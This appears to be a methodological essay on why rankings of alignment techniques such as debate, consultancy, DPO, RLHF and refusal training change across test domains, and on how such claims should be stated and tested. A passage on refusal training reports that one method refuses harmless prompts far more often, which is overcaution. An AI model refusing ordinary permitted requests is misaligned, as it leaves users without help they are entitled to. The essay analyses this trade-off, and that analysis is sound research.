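Suppose a test contains two types of item and each of two methods does better on a different type. The overall winner then depends on the share of each type, even if neither method changes.

In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and in debate, one of the debaters does. Judges accept that model's right answers more often in consultancy than in debate, but they also catch fewer of its wrong ones.

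Let p be the share of questions on which the adviser is right. Let a be the judge's accuracy on those questions and b its accuracy on the others, with C for consultancy and D for debate. Then

consultancy's accuracy = p aC + (1 − p) bC

debate's accuracy = p aD + (1 − p) bD

and consultancy leads by

p (aC − aD) − (1 − p) (bD − bC)

Setting this lead to zero and solving for p gives the crossing point:

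p* = (bD − bC) / ((aC − aD) + (bD − bC))

With the invented rates aC = 0.95, bC = 0.25, aD = 0.85 and bD = 0.50, consultancy gains 0.10 on each question where the adviser is right and loses 0.25 on each question where the adviser is wrong. p* is therefore 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71.

| Adviser right | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| 71.4% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 88% | 86.6% | 80.8% |

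In the open-role results from Kenton and colleagues, p was 88% for reading questions, 84% for closed questions and 71% for image questions. With the invented rates, consultancy would lead on the first two and tie on the third, which is roughly what Kenton and colleagues found with weaker judges. This match is only an illustration. A real test would estimate the four rates on one group of tasks and use them to predict the ranking on another.

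The same arithmetic can explain why debate won when roles were assigned. A consultant with an assigned role defends the right answer exactly half the time, so consultancy's accuracy would fall to 60% if the rates stayed the same. Debate would stay at 80.8% on the reading questions, because both answers have a defender whether or not roles are assigned.

The rates do change slightly, though. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse when an open consultant chose a wrong answer than when a consultant was told to defend one. They suspect that the questions a consultant gets wrong are harder than average. If this effect lowered bC from 0.25 to 0.15 and the other rates stayed the same, p* would rise to 0.78.

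A better adviser also raises p, even when the questions stay the same. Consultancy could therefore overtake debate as models improve, even if judges catch no more of the adviser's mistakes. But if one method is better on both types of item, changing the share of each type cannot reverse the ranking.

For refusal training, p is the share of harmful prompts. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the smallest DirectRefusal model's error rate was 29.7 percentage points lower than SafeChain's on harmful prompts but 83.6 points higher on harmless ones. Their overall error rates are therefore equal when the share of harmful prompts is 83.6 / (29.7 + 83.6), or about 74%. The published average gave harmful prompts a weight of 75%, just above this crossing point, so DirectRefusal came out narrowly ahead. For the two larger models, the crossing points are 72% and 63%.

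Ordinary users send far fewer harmful requests than that. If 1% of prompts were harmful, the smallest DirectRefusal model would rank higher only if one harmful answer counted as much as about 280 needless refusals. That number would be lower if the model refused ordinary prompts less often than it refused the harmless prompts in the test.

Yuan and colleagues found safe completion more helpful than refusal training on all three kinds of prompt, so a different mix of prompts would change the size of its lead but not which technique ranks higher.

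*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) directly tested how the mix of questions affects rankings, though it ranked models instead of alignment techniques. The researchers repeatedly built 1,000-question tests using four methods, one of which copied the mix of questions on Chatbot Arena. Changing the mix reversed the order of some pairs of models, even when the overall ranking stayed much the same.

### Gaps in the training data

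A preference dataset contains only some of the answers a model could give. Song, Swamy and colleagues proved in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) that these gaps can harm DPO more than RLHF.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two equally often and never gives the third, so the third never appears in the preference pairs. The ideal model would give the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between these two probabilities, which is 1.5. Probabilities of 54% and 36% have the same ratio, and so do 6% and 4%. The loss is therefore the same whether the model gives the third answer 0%, 10% or 90% of the time, although no rater has ever seen that answer.

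RLHF guards against this because its drift penalty, β h(y), applies to answers the model generates during training. An answer that the reference model almost never generates has a very large h(y), so the penalty discourages it. Song and colleagues showed that if the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the trained model's average drift can't exceed 2R/β.

They also derived limits on how far each method can fall short of the best possible model:

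DPO's shortfall ≤ constant × C × √ε

RLHF's shortfall ≤ constant × C′ × √ε

Here ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers, assumed equal for both methods. C is the largest factor by which any model could make an answer more likely than the reference does. C′ is the largest such factor among models that stay within the drift limit, so it is never larger than C and may be much smaller.

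These are worst-case limits, so they don't imply that RLHF always performs better. C′ can also be very large. The proof assumes that each answer has a fixed underlying score that determines how often raters prefer it, which rules out circular preferences. It also assumes that RLHF training finds the best model for its learned reward.

The theory's most important assumption for comparisons across domains is that training and test prompts come from the same source. The theory can explain a reversal between two domains if each has its own training data and one dataset has larger gaps. It doesn't directly cover a model trained on one domain and tested on another. PPO's recovery on news articles after training on Reddit posts looks like an example of better coverage, but it occurred with only one of the two base models.

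To test the role of the drift penalty, Song and colleagues built HyPO, which adds to DPO a drift penalty measured on the model's own answers and needs no extra preference labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% with a 2.8-billion-parameter one. These figures are averages of three runs, and the gains are about two standard errors for the smaller model and more than five for the larger. Drift fell by 40% and 29%, respectively. HyPO's win rates were still lower than those published for PPO.

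With a larger model trained on chat data, HyPO beat DPO on two chat tests, but their averages over five knowledge and reasoning tests differed by only 0.17 points. Controlling drift may therefore matter more for open-ended answers, where a model has more ways to stray from the data.

A more direct test would be to remove one kind of answer from the preference pairs and retrain both methods. If coverage is the cause, DPO's performance should drop more than RLHF's on the same test prompts.

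### Models too weak for the task

DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution, but a real model may not be able to represent it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out which method should perform better when the reward model, the main model or both are too limited. The analysis assumes unlimited preference data, perfect optimization and the same kind of underlying score for each answer.

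| | Main model can represent the best behaviour | Main model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Tie | RLHF at least as good |
| Reward model cannot | DPO at least as good | Either can win |

RLHF learns about preferences only through the reward model. If the reward model is too simple, RLHF optimizes a distorted goal, while DPO can still learn from the preferences directly. If the model being trained is the limited one, RLHF trains it toward the highest reward it can reach, while DPO trains it to predict the raters' choices as well as it can, and the results can differ.

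Shi and colleagues checked these predictions with GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, and prompts from a safety dataset. A separate model supplied the "true" reward. They weakened the main model by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the main model was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. DPO also did better when both were weak, which they attribute to a particularly limited reward model. Their version of DPO collects new preferences during training, so an outdated dataset doesn't explain these results.

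The ranking in this experiment changed while the prompts and scoring stayed the same, so the domain didn't cause the change. But switching domains could also change the ranking if it made the true reward harder to represent. In maths, checking an answer may be much easier than producing it, which should favour RLHF. DPO should do better where quality depends on subtle judgments, because a small reward model may miss too much. Researchers could test this by giving RLHF a better reward model in a domain where it loses. If RLHF catches up, the old reward model was probably the cause.

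The ranking can also depend on the amount of preference data. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward could depend on d features of an answer, but only k of them matter. With n preference pairs, the error of a reward model shrinks roughly as k log(d)/n, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log(d) is about 69, compared with 1,000 for d. DPO is at a disadvantage because it has to learn how each word affects the rest of the answer, which can involve all the features.

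The proof of this gap is narrow, since its limit on DPO applies only when n is at least about d², or a million pairs in this example. The faster rate for reward models also requires a method that is hard to compute when there are many features. The practical alternative has a guaranteed rate of √(k log(d)/n), which is worse than d/n when n is this large. In the paper's experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, however, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. RLHF should therefore have its largest advantage in domains with few preference labels and a simple reward.

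Both theories define success as reward minus the drift penalty. Most benchmarks count only correct or preferred answers, so a method can score higher than another on the theoretical measure but lower on the benchmark.

### Unequal preparation

A model may do well on a test because its earlier training included similar tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that benchmarks ranked models more alike once every model had received the same training for each test. Assuming no ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from about 24% to 12%.

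Agreement improved after the extra training for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Before it, agreement was low even between tests of the same subject, so different subjects can't explain all of the original disagreement. The average tau between the two maths benchmarks was 0.55 before the extra training and 0.84 after it. Zhang and colleagues trained the models fairly thoroughly, trying three learning rates for each combination of model and benchmark and keeping the best result on separate validation questions.

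But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. After the extra training, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models built with more computation scored higher on it. Much of the agreement may therefore come from large models beating small ones almost everywhere. Alignment techniques usually start from the same base model, so differences in size can't keep their ranking stable.

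In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) came closer to comparing techniques. They compared a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average than the original.

Wang and Heckel then trained every model on one question with a known answer. Next, they had each model answer the benchmark's own questions repeatedly and rewarded the most common answer to each question, without using the answer key. After this training, the average gap almost disappeared. Only the DeepSeek-R1-Distill version, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead.

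They conclude that much of the reported improvement came from familiarity with the tasks. That is plausible, but the preparation was itself reinforcement learning on maths questions, so it may have taught the original model what the other versions had already learned. The 27-point gap also came from scores in different papers, which may have used different test settings.

The choice of practice data can also create differences. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, its accuracy on the maths test MATH500 varied by more than 16 points. With their own method, changing the first practice question moved the score by less than 1 point.

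*Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, preparing models equally by tuning each one before the test gives developers stable incentives and ranks the models by their underlying quality.

Giving each model the same training on a task before testing it makes sense for comparing DPO and SimPO if engineers will train the model on each new task anyway. It makes less sense for refusal training, because users get the model as released and further training can weaken its refusals. A safety technique that works only after training on the test prompts does not make the released model safe.

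Kenton and colleagues suspect that standard training favours direct answering over debate because the training data contains many ordinary questions and few debates. If so, training the judge on debates should improve debate's results relative to direct answering on closed tasks. Adding six worked examples to the judge's instructions made no significant difference, but this is a much weaker intervention than training.

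### A new set of images

Rankings can also survive a large change of domain. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the main test for image recognition in the 2010s. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built ImageNot, a dataset of similar size with 1,000 different categories. They chose the images by matching web captions to category names, with no human labelling, so many labels were wrong.

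They then trained nine network designs, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to much newer ones, from scratch on the new images. Accuracy was far lower than on ImageNet, falling from about 85% to 60% for the best design and from 57% to 40% for AlexNet. But all nine kept their order, and their improvements over AlexNet were also nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets.

Because Salaudeen and Hardt knew the expected order, they might have kept tuning a design until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they set the same tuning budget for every design in advance. They would widen the range of settings only if some design failed to train at all.

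The closest parallel among alignment studies is the work by Spangher and colleagues, who also trained every method separately for each task. About 22% of their pairs of methods changed order, compared with none of the 36 pairs of image designs. One likely reason is that the image designs span a decade of progress and differ widely in accuracy, while many preference optimization methods are nearly tied. Even for images, the order of close competitors was less certain. Most of the best designs had overlapping error bars on a smaller dataset, and earlier research had found less consistent rankings on older, smaller datasets.

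The image designs were also built for a single goal, accuracy, whereas refusal techniques have to balance two kinds of error. Training each technique on the new domain wouldn't remove that trade-off. The two studies therefore give good reason to expect large quality differences to carry over when training is comparable, but not small differences or differences in how techniques balance competing goals.

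### Separating the domain from tuning, size and noise

Many reversals may be noise. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) ranked 16 image-text models by two related measures. Of the 120 pairs of models, 31 changed order between the measures, but only 2 of those 31 had differences larger than noise on both.

A ranking found in one set of domains may also not hold in another set of the same kind. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) examined this problem with 21 speech recognition models tested on 50 languages. The researchers first simulated 5,000 new tests with different speakers but the same languages. Of the 210 pairs of models, 201 kept their order in at least 97.5% of the simulations. When the languages varied too, only 183 did. The order of the 18 pairs that met this threshold only in the first case was secure for those 50 languages but might change with another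 50. Alignment researchers could run the same analysis on domains instead of languages, but they would need many more domains than the two or three that most studies include.

Uneven tuning is harder to rule out because identical settings can still favour one method. Li used the same learning rate for every method, although the methods' losses differ in scale and may need different rates. Model size can also change along with the test. Li's version of GRPO trailed supervised fine-tuning by 1.5 points at 0.5 billion parameters and led by 3.6 at 1.5 billion. However, the larger models were given eight worked examples before each question and the smaller ones none, so size may not be the only cause of the reversal.

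A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the factors, could separate these explanations. Suppose DPO appears to beat RLHF on maths but lose on safety. Researchers would use each method to train models of two sizes on maths data and, separately, on safety data, making eight combinations. They would give each combination the same number of tuning runs, then train four final models with different seeds and test all 32 on both domains.

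| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Noise | The order varies between seeds or between fresh samples of test items |
| Uneven tuning | The reversal appears with default settings but not after tuning |
| Model size | The order on the same test differs between the two sizes |
| Unequal preparation | The reversal disappears when every model trains on data from the domain it is tested on |
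| Test domain | The reversal remains at both sizes after tuning, whichever data the models trained on |

If the reversal does come from the test domain, researchers can check whether item mix explains it by reweighting both tests to have the same share of each item type. Testing the other explanations takes extra runs, with the missing answers added to the training data to test coverage, or with a better reward model to test whether the old one was too weak.

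None of the preference optimization studies described here varied all of these factors together. Li varied the model size but not the training task, and Spangher and colleagues did the reverse.

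## How should a claim that one technique is better be stated and tested?

Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate outperformed consultancy when they told the consultant which answer to defend, but this didn't hold on reading questions when the consultant chose the answer. Researchers should state any conditions that a claim like this depends on, and test it in a way that doesn't favour the result they hope for.

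### What the claim should include

Many papers leave out basic information about uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% of those papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The table lists what a claim of superiority should contain. The last column separates published advice from suggestions that go beyond it.

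| Part of the claim | What to state | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The kind of task, how researchers chose the items, the scoring rule, and what the claim leaves out | Bean and colleagues |
| Models | Their family and size, and whether the technique trained them | Suggestion |
| Judge | Who the human raters were, or which model judged and with what instructions | Bean and colleagues for people, suggestion for models |
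| Baseline | The strongest simple alternative as well as the usual one | Suggestion |
| Gap | Its size and uncertainty | Bean and colleagues |
| Expected failure | A domain where the lead should vanish or reverse, and the result there | Suggestion |

In this form, "debate outperforms consultancy" becomes:

One experiment compared debate with consultancy on 128 two-option questions from each of nine datasets. Gemini Pro 1.5 did the arguing, without training for either protocol, and the judges were AI models ranging from Gemma 7B to Pro 1.5 itself. Judges chose the right answer more often after a three-round debate than after a consultancy in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate's lead was significant on reading questions where the text was hidden from the judge and on questions where everyone had the same information, but uncertain on questions with images.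 Consultancy did better on reading questions when the consultant chose its own answer. Debate clearly beat judges answering alone only when the text was hidden, and even then not with the weakest judge.

The size of debate's lead is still missing. Kenton and colleagues plot the accuracies in charts, but anyone deciding whether debate is worth the extra resources needs the lead in percentage points for each judge.

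The result from Elasky and colleagues could be restated in a similar way, with a number. With Qwen3.5-35B judging competitive programming solutions, adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 7.3 points over open consultancy under simple instructions. "Debate outperforms consultancy" could describe either study, although they used different baselines, scores and forms of debate.

A claim that one technique is better should be tested where it is expected to fail, because success where everyone expects it adds little evidence. Khan and colleagues had traced much of debate's success to verified quotes, so a sceptic could have predicted that its lead over consultancy would vanish when there was no hidden text to quote. Kenton and colleagues tested five such tasks and debate still beat consultancy, which supports the claim that debate is better than consultancy more than five further reading tests would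 have. Debate's lead over direct answering mostly did vanish on those tasks, so the claim that debate beats direct answering should be restricted to tasks with hidden text.

### Choosing the domains first

Researchers who choose domains after seeing the scores can make almost any technique look good. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival. It combined nine selections from the comparison's 18 datasets with two performance measures, four ways to fill in missing results and four ways to combine scores, giving 288 analyses.

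Eight of the 13 methods ranked first in at least one analysis, and four others ranked as high as second. The remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, ranked as high as third even though it uses no information about individual patients. Ten of the 13 came last or tied for last at least once.

No honest researcher would try all 288 analyses, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a milder form of selective analysis. They started from the original analysis, went through the four choices one at a time, and kept whichever option most helped a favoured method. For eight of the 13 methods, this produced the best rank found in any of the 288 analyses. Eleven methods needed no more than two changes.

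The performance measure and the datasets affected the rankings most. But the rankings don't account for uncertainty, and every selection of datasets except the full set had only 8 to 10, so many of the changes may be nominal flips. Even a nominal flip can mislead a reader who sees only the one analysis that a paper reports.

Nießl and colleagues endorse earlier advice to set the rules for including datasets before the study begins. The survival study used such rules to take every cancer dataset in a public archive that had five types of molecular data and more than 100 samples, then exclude those with too few deaths or missing data types. A study of refusal training could similarly include every public set of borderline prompts with at least 300 items and human-checked labels. Because readers can't see when researchers made their choices, a dated plan should be published before the tests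 are run.

Unplanned results are still useful if the paper labels them as unplanned. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrects its primary tests for multiple comparisons and treats separate analyses of the benchmarks BBQ and SafetyBench as exploratory. Likewise, if researchers notice that the ranking of two techniques reverses in a domain they hadn't planned to analyze, they should treat the reversal as a hypothesis until they test it on new data.

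Hidden test data offer stronger protection. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outside researchers can contribute datasets. A team could submit two models that differ only in their alignment technique, without being able to tune either to the test data.

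### Equal tuning and full tables

Ideally, the people running a comparison are equally experienced with every method, which Nießl and colleagues treat as part of being neutral. People who have just invented one of the methods rarely have equal experience with the others, but setting equal tuning budgets in advance partly makes up for this.

Equal tuning can mean the same number of trials or the same amount of computing. GRPO generates answers during training and standard DPO doesn't, so a GRPO trial usually takes more computing. Researchers should say which they held equal. They could also report each technique's best score after 1, 5 and 20 trials, because a technique that wins only after 20 is a poor choice for a team that can run only five.

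Oversight protocols also need tuning, and their settings are mostly instructions. When Elasky and colleagues tried simpler judge instructions, consultancy improved in one pairing, which roughly halved debate's lead. Tuning only the debate instructions is therefore likely to overstate debate's advantage.

The results table should show every technique in every domain, with standard errors and the number of failed runs or unreadable answers. Elasky and colleagues compared protocols only on questions that had valid results in every format. This keeps the comparison fair, but without the failure counts it could hide how often a protocol fails.

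A full table also lets other researchers look for patterns in where each technique wins. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) fits a statistical model in which performance depends on the algorithm, how its settings were chosen, measured features of the dataset such as its size, and interactions between these. An interaction between algorithm and dataset size, for example, could predict which algorithm will win on a new dataset of known size. The model also gives each dataset its own baseline to allow for differences in difficulty. The baseline shifts every algorithm's score equally, so the model can still be overconfident if an algorithm's lead varies between datasets for reasons nobody measured.

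For alignment techniques, the measured features of a domain could include the share of harmful prompts, the length of answers and the base model's starting accuracy. Most studies have too few domains to estimate the effects of many such features, but researchers could pool results from several studies that publish full tables.

### Does the test stand for the right domain?

Construct validity is how well a score reflects what it is supposed to measure. Only 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented evidence of it for their benchmark. In 12.3%, all the test items came from readily accessible datasets, and 7.0% relied entirely on random sampling. These percentages are approximate because agreement between reviewers was only moderate. People also disagree about what many of the alignment benchmarks measure, as with "harmlessness".

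Bean and colleagues recommend explaining each step from the concept being measured to the task, the items and the score. They apply this advice to GSM8K and judge the benchmark a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but ask for more clarity when people extend the results to "logical reasoning". Li's ranking of preference optimization methods on GSM8K therefore supports a claim about grade-school maths much better than one about reasoning.

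Researchers can also test validity with data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria from psychology. Tests of the same ability should give related scores (convergent validity), and the scores should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). For a claim about techniques, a natural convergent test is to check whether two test sets meant to represent the same domain favour the same technique. The sets of safety prompts that Janiak and colleagues used fail this test for KTO and PPO, so no single set can support a claim about safety in general.

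Unequal preparation can also make two tests disagree, as Wang and Heckel found with the maths tests GSM8K and MathQA, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that the tests measure different abilities. Researchers should rule out unequal preparation before they split a domain in two.

### How many domains are enough?

Suppose A beats B in each of k domains, by more than noise every time, and researchers drew those domains at random from a long list. Let r be the share of domains on the list where B is really better. The chance of drawing k domains without meeting a reversal is

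(1 − r)^k

The 95% upper bound on r is the value that makes this chance 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Domains tested, no reversals | Upper bound on the reversal rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even if A wins in all nine tested domains, it could therefore still lose in more than a quarter of all domains on the list. If A loses in one of the nine, the bound rises to 43%. A near-tie can't count as a win, because B may really be ahead in that domain.

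The bound applies only to the list of domains that researchers sampled from, and it gives rarely used domains the same weight as common ones. If researchers instead sample domains in proportion to how often people use them, the bound applies to the share of use rather than the share of domains.

The nine tasks in Kenton and colleagues' experiments don't justify the 28% bound. The researchers chose them for good reasons, such as comparison with earlier work, quick experiments or familiarity, but not at random. All nine have two answer options and an answer key, and two are versions of the same science test, GPQA. If results for tasks in the same group (reading, closed or image) always reversed together, nine tasks would give no more information than three, and the bound would be 63% even with a clear win in every group.

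Benchmarks in general overlap a great deal. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares 16 AI systems on more than 50 benchmarks and finds that a single underlying factor explains 67.1% of the variation in scores. Much of that factor may be general ability, which matters less when two techniques start from the same base model. Still, researchers shouldn't count 50 benchmarks as 50 independent domains.

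Hand-picked domains can be a harder test than random ones. If critics of a technique choose the five domains where they most expect it to fail and it wins in all five, that is strong evidence for it, though no formula converts the result into a statistical bound. A study could use both, using the random sample for the estimate and the critics' choices to look for failures.

### Combining the domains

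Sometimes a reader needs one ranking from several domains. In the earlier example with invented techniques, A scored 76 on maths, 64 on coding, 60 on summarization and 56 on safety. On the same domains, B scored 68, 60, 57 and 59, and C scored 66, 56, 51 and 47. The best technique depends on how the reader combines these scores.

| Way to combine | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 64 | 61 | 55 | A |
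| Average rank | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3 | A |
| Lowest score | 56 | 57 | 47 | B |
| Largest deficit to the best technique in a domain | 3 | 8 | 12 | A |
| Weighted by use: 70% safety, 10% each for the rest | 59.2 | 59.8 | 50.2 | B |

Domains where the techniques' scores differ most have the most influence on the average score. Replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones shrinks the score gaps between models on that task but leaves their expected order unchanged. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) searched for the combination of such changes that altered the overall ranking most. It reversed the order of 12% of model pairs on SuperGLUE, whose tasks rank models similarly, and 54% on the more varied OpenLLM benchmark.

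Across benchmarks, disagreement among tasks had a 0.96 correlation with this instability. The search could replace nearly all of a task's labels with random answers. When at least half the labels had to stay intact, the figure for OpenLLM fell to 13%.

If the techniques rank in the same order in every domain, no set of positive weights can change that order. The more the domains disagree, the more the overall ranking depends on the weights. Dropping varied domains would make the ranking steadier only by hiding the disagreement. Researchers can instead report the weights at which the winner changes. With the other three domains weighted equally, B overtakes A once safety has more than 62.5% of the total weight.

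Comparing techniques by rank avoids the problem of unequal scales, but adding a third technique can then change the order of the other two. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three competitors.

| Tasks | Order before | Order after adding S |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S joins, P and Q each win 10 pairwise contests. Afterwards, Q wins 19 and P wins 16, although their order hasn't changed on any task. (Zhang and Hardt print a value equivalent to 17 wins for P, but their rankings give 16.)

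This also happens with real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) averaged the ranks of language models on accuracy, speed and length of output. On a world history test, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. They found similar changes in 44 of 57 subjects.

Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that this problem isn't limited to average ranks. With three or more competitors, no method that uses only rankings can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, including that a third competitor never affects the order of two others. Gordienko and colleagues argue that real rankings are often regular enough to avoid the problem. For example, all the models may fit on a single line, with each measure giving higher ranks to models near its own best point. This pattern held across all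 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined, or about 41%.

A claim that A beats B involves only two techniques, so researchers can avoid the problem by leaving out other techniques and combining A's lead over B in each domain, as Demšar does with Wilcoxon's test.

The lowest score suits cases where one bad failure outweighs many small gains. However, it can make a technique look bad because a domain is hard for every technique, which is why A has a worse lowest score than B even though A's largest deficit is smaller. The lowest score also tends to fall as researchers add domains, since any new domain could produce a lower one.

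Weights based on expected use come closest to what a developer needs, but someone has to supply them. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) learns them from examples of which of two models is preferable. It used more than 4,000 models, whereas studies of alignment techniques seldom compare more than 20 of them. Its preferences also came from a reward model's scores, not from users. For safety, a sensible weight is how often a kind of request occurs multiplied by how much harm a mistake would do.

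### Objections

Developers have to choose one model to release, but a general claim that one technique is better helps them only if what their users ask for resembles the average of someone else's tests. A full table of results lets them apply their own weights. In the invented example, a developer who gives safety less than 62.5% of the weight can choose A without settling the exact figure. If the techniques rank in the same order in every domain that matters to a developer, the qualifications don't make the choice harder.

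Cost is a more serious objection, but testing more domains doesn't have to mean asking more questions. Suppose A's true lead varies between domains with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the whole budget of questions would measure the lead in a single domain with a standard error of 1.5 points. If researchers divide the questions equally among k randomly chosen domains, the variance of A's average lead is

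4²/k + 1.5²

Spreading the same total number of questions over ten domains instead of two reduces the standard error of the average lead from 3.2 points to 2.0. But each domain then gets fewer questions, so the standard error within a single domain rises from 2.1 points to 4.7, which makes it harder to establish that the ranking flips in a particular domain.

Bean and colleagues also note that a small, well-sampled test can be more valid and cheaper to run than a larger one. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reports that a few well-chosen tasks from a benchmark could often reproduce its full ranking, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.99. Those tasks were chosen with the results already known, so tasks chosen in advance would match the ranking less closely. Training costs are harder to reduce. If researchers retrain every technique for every domain, these costs grow with each domain, even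 when test data is shared.

A qualified claim can be falsified if researchers state the qualifications in advance, specifying where the technique should win and where it shouldn't. The objection that qualified claims are unfalsifiable does apply to qualifications added after a failure, because someone who excludes every domain where the technique loses can never be wrong. If researchers narrow a claim after it fails, they should test the narrower version on new data. Others must also be able to check independently whether the condition holds. For example, "debate works with suitable judges" can't be tested if the only sign of a suitable judge is that debate worked.

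### Measuring a condition instead

A claim that one technique is better might apply to untested tasks if it states a measurable condition rather than a list of domains. Elasky and colleagues give two such conditions for using debate to score answers: the critic is better than the judge at recognising right solutions, and the judge verifies the critic's claims. They advise anyone planning to use debate this way to check both conditions first on the kind of task they care about.

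This can replace a claim such as "debate helps on puzzles" with a riskier one that applies to any task. One well-measured case where both conditions held and debate still didn't help would count against the broader claim. Elasky and colleagues say the check doesn't transfer cleanly to debates with assigned sides, and they haven't tested it on tasks where a program can't check the answer, such as judging research proposals.

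The check saves less work than it seems to. Measuring how well the critic and the judge recognise right solutions requires problems with known answers, and a developer who has those could run debate and consultancy on them and compare the results. Finding out whether the judge checks the critic's claims also requires running some debates. Debate is meant for problems where no one has an answer key, and on those a developer can't directly measure the gap between the critic and the judge.

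A claim that one technique is better would be more useful if it stated conditions that can be checked without an answer key. One such condition is whether the judge can see the source text, which correctly separates most of the cases where debate beat direct answering from those where it didn't. It doesn't account for the gains on coding problems and puzzles, where the judge saw everything, so it is at best a partial explanation.

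Researchers can test any such condition with the same bound as before. They would draw domains at random, measure the condition in each, and write down which technique should win before running the comparison. If all 20 predictions were right, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong predictions would be 14%. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 correct predictions in a row.
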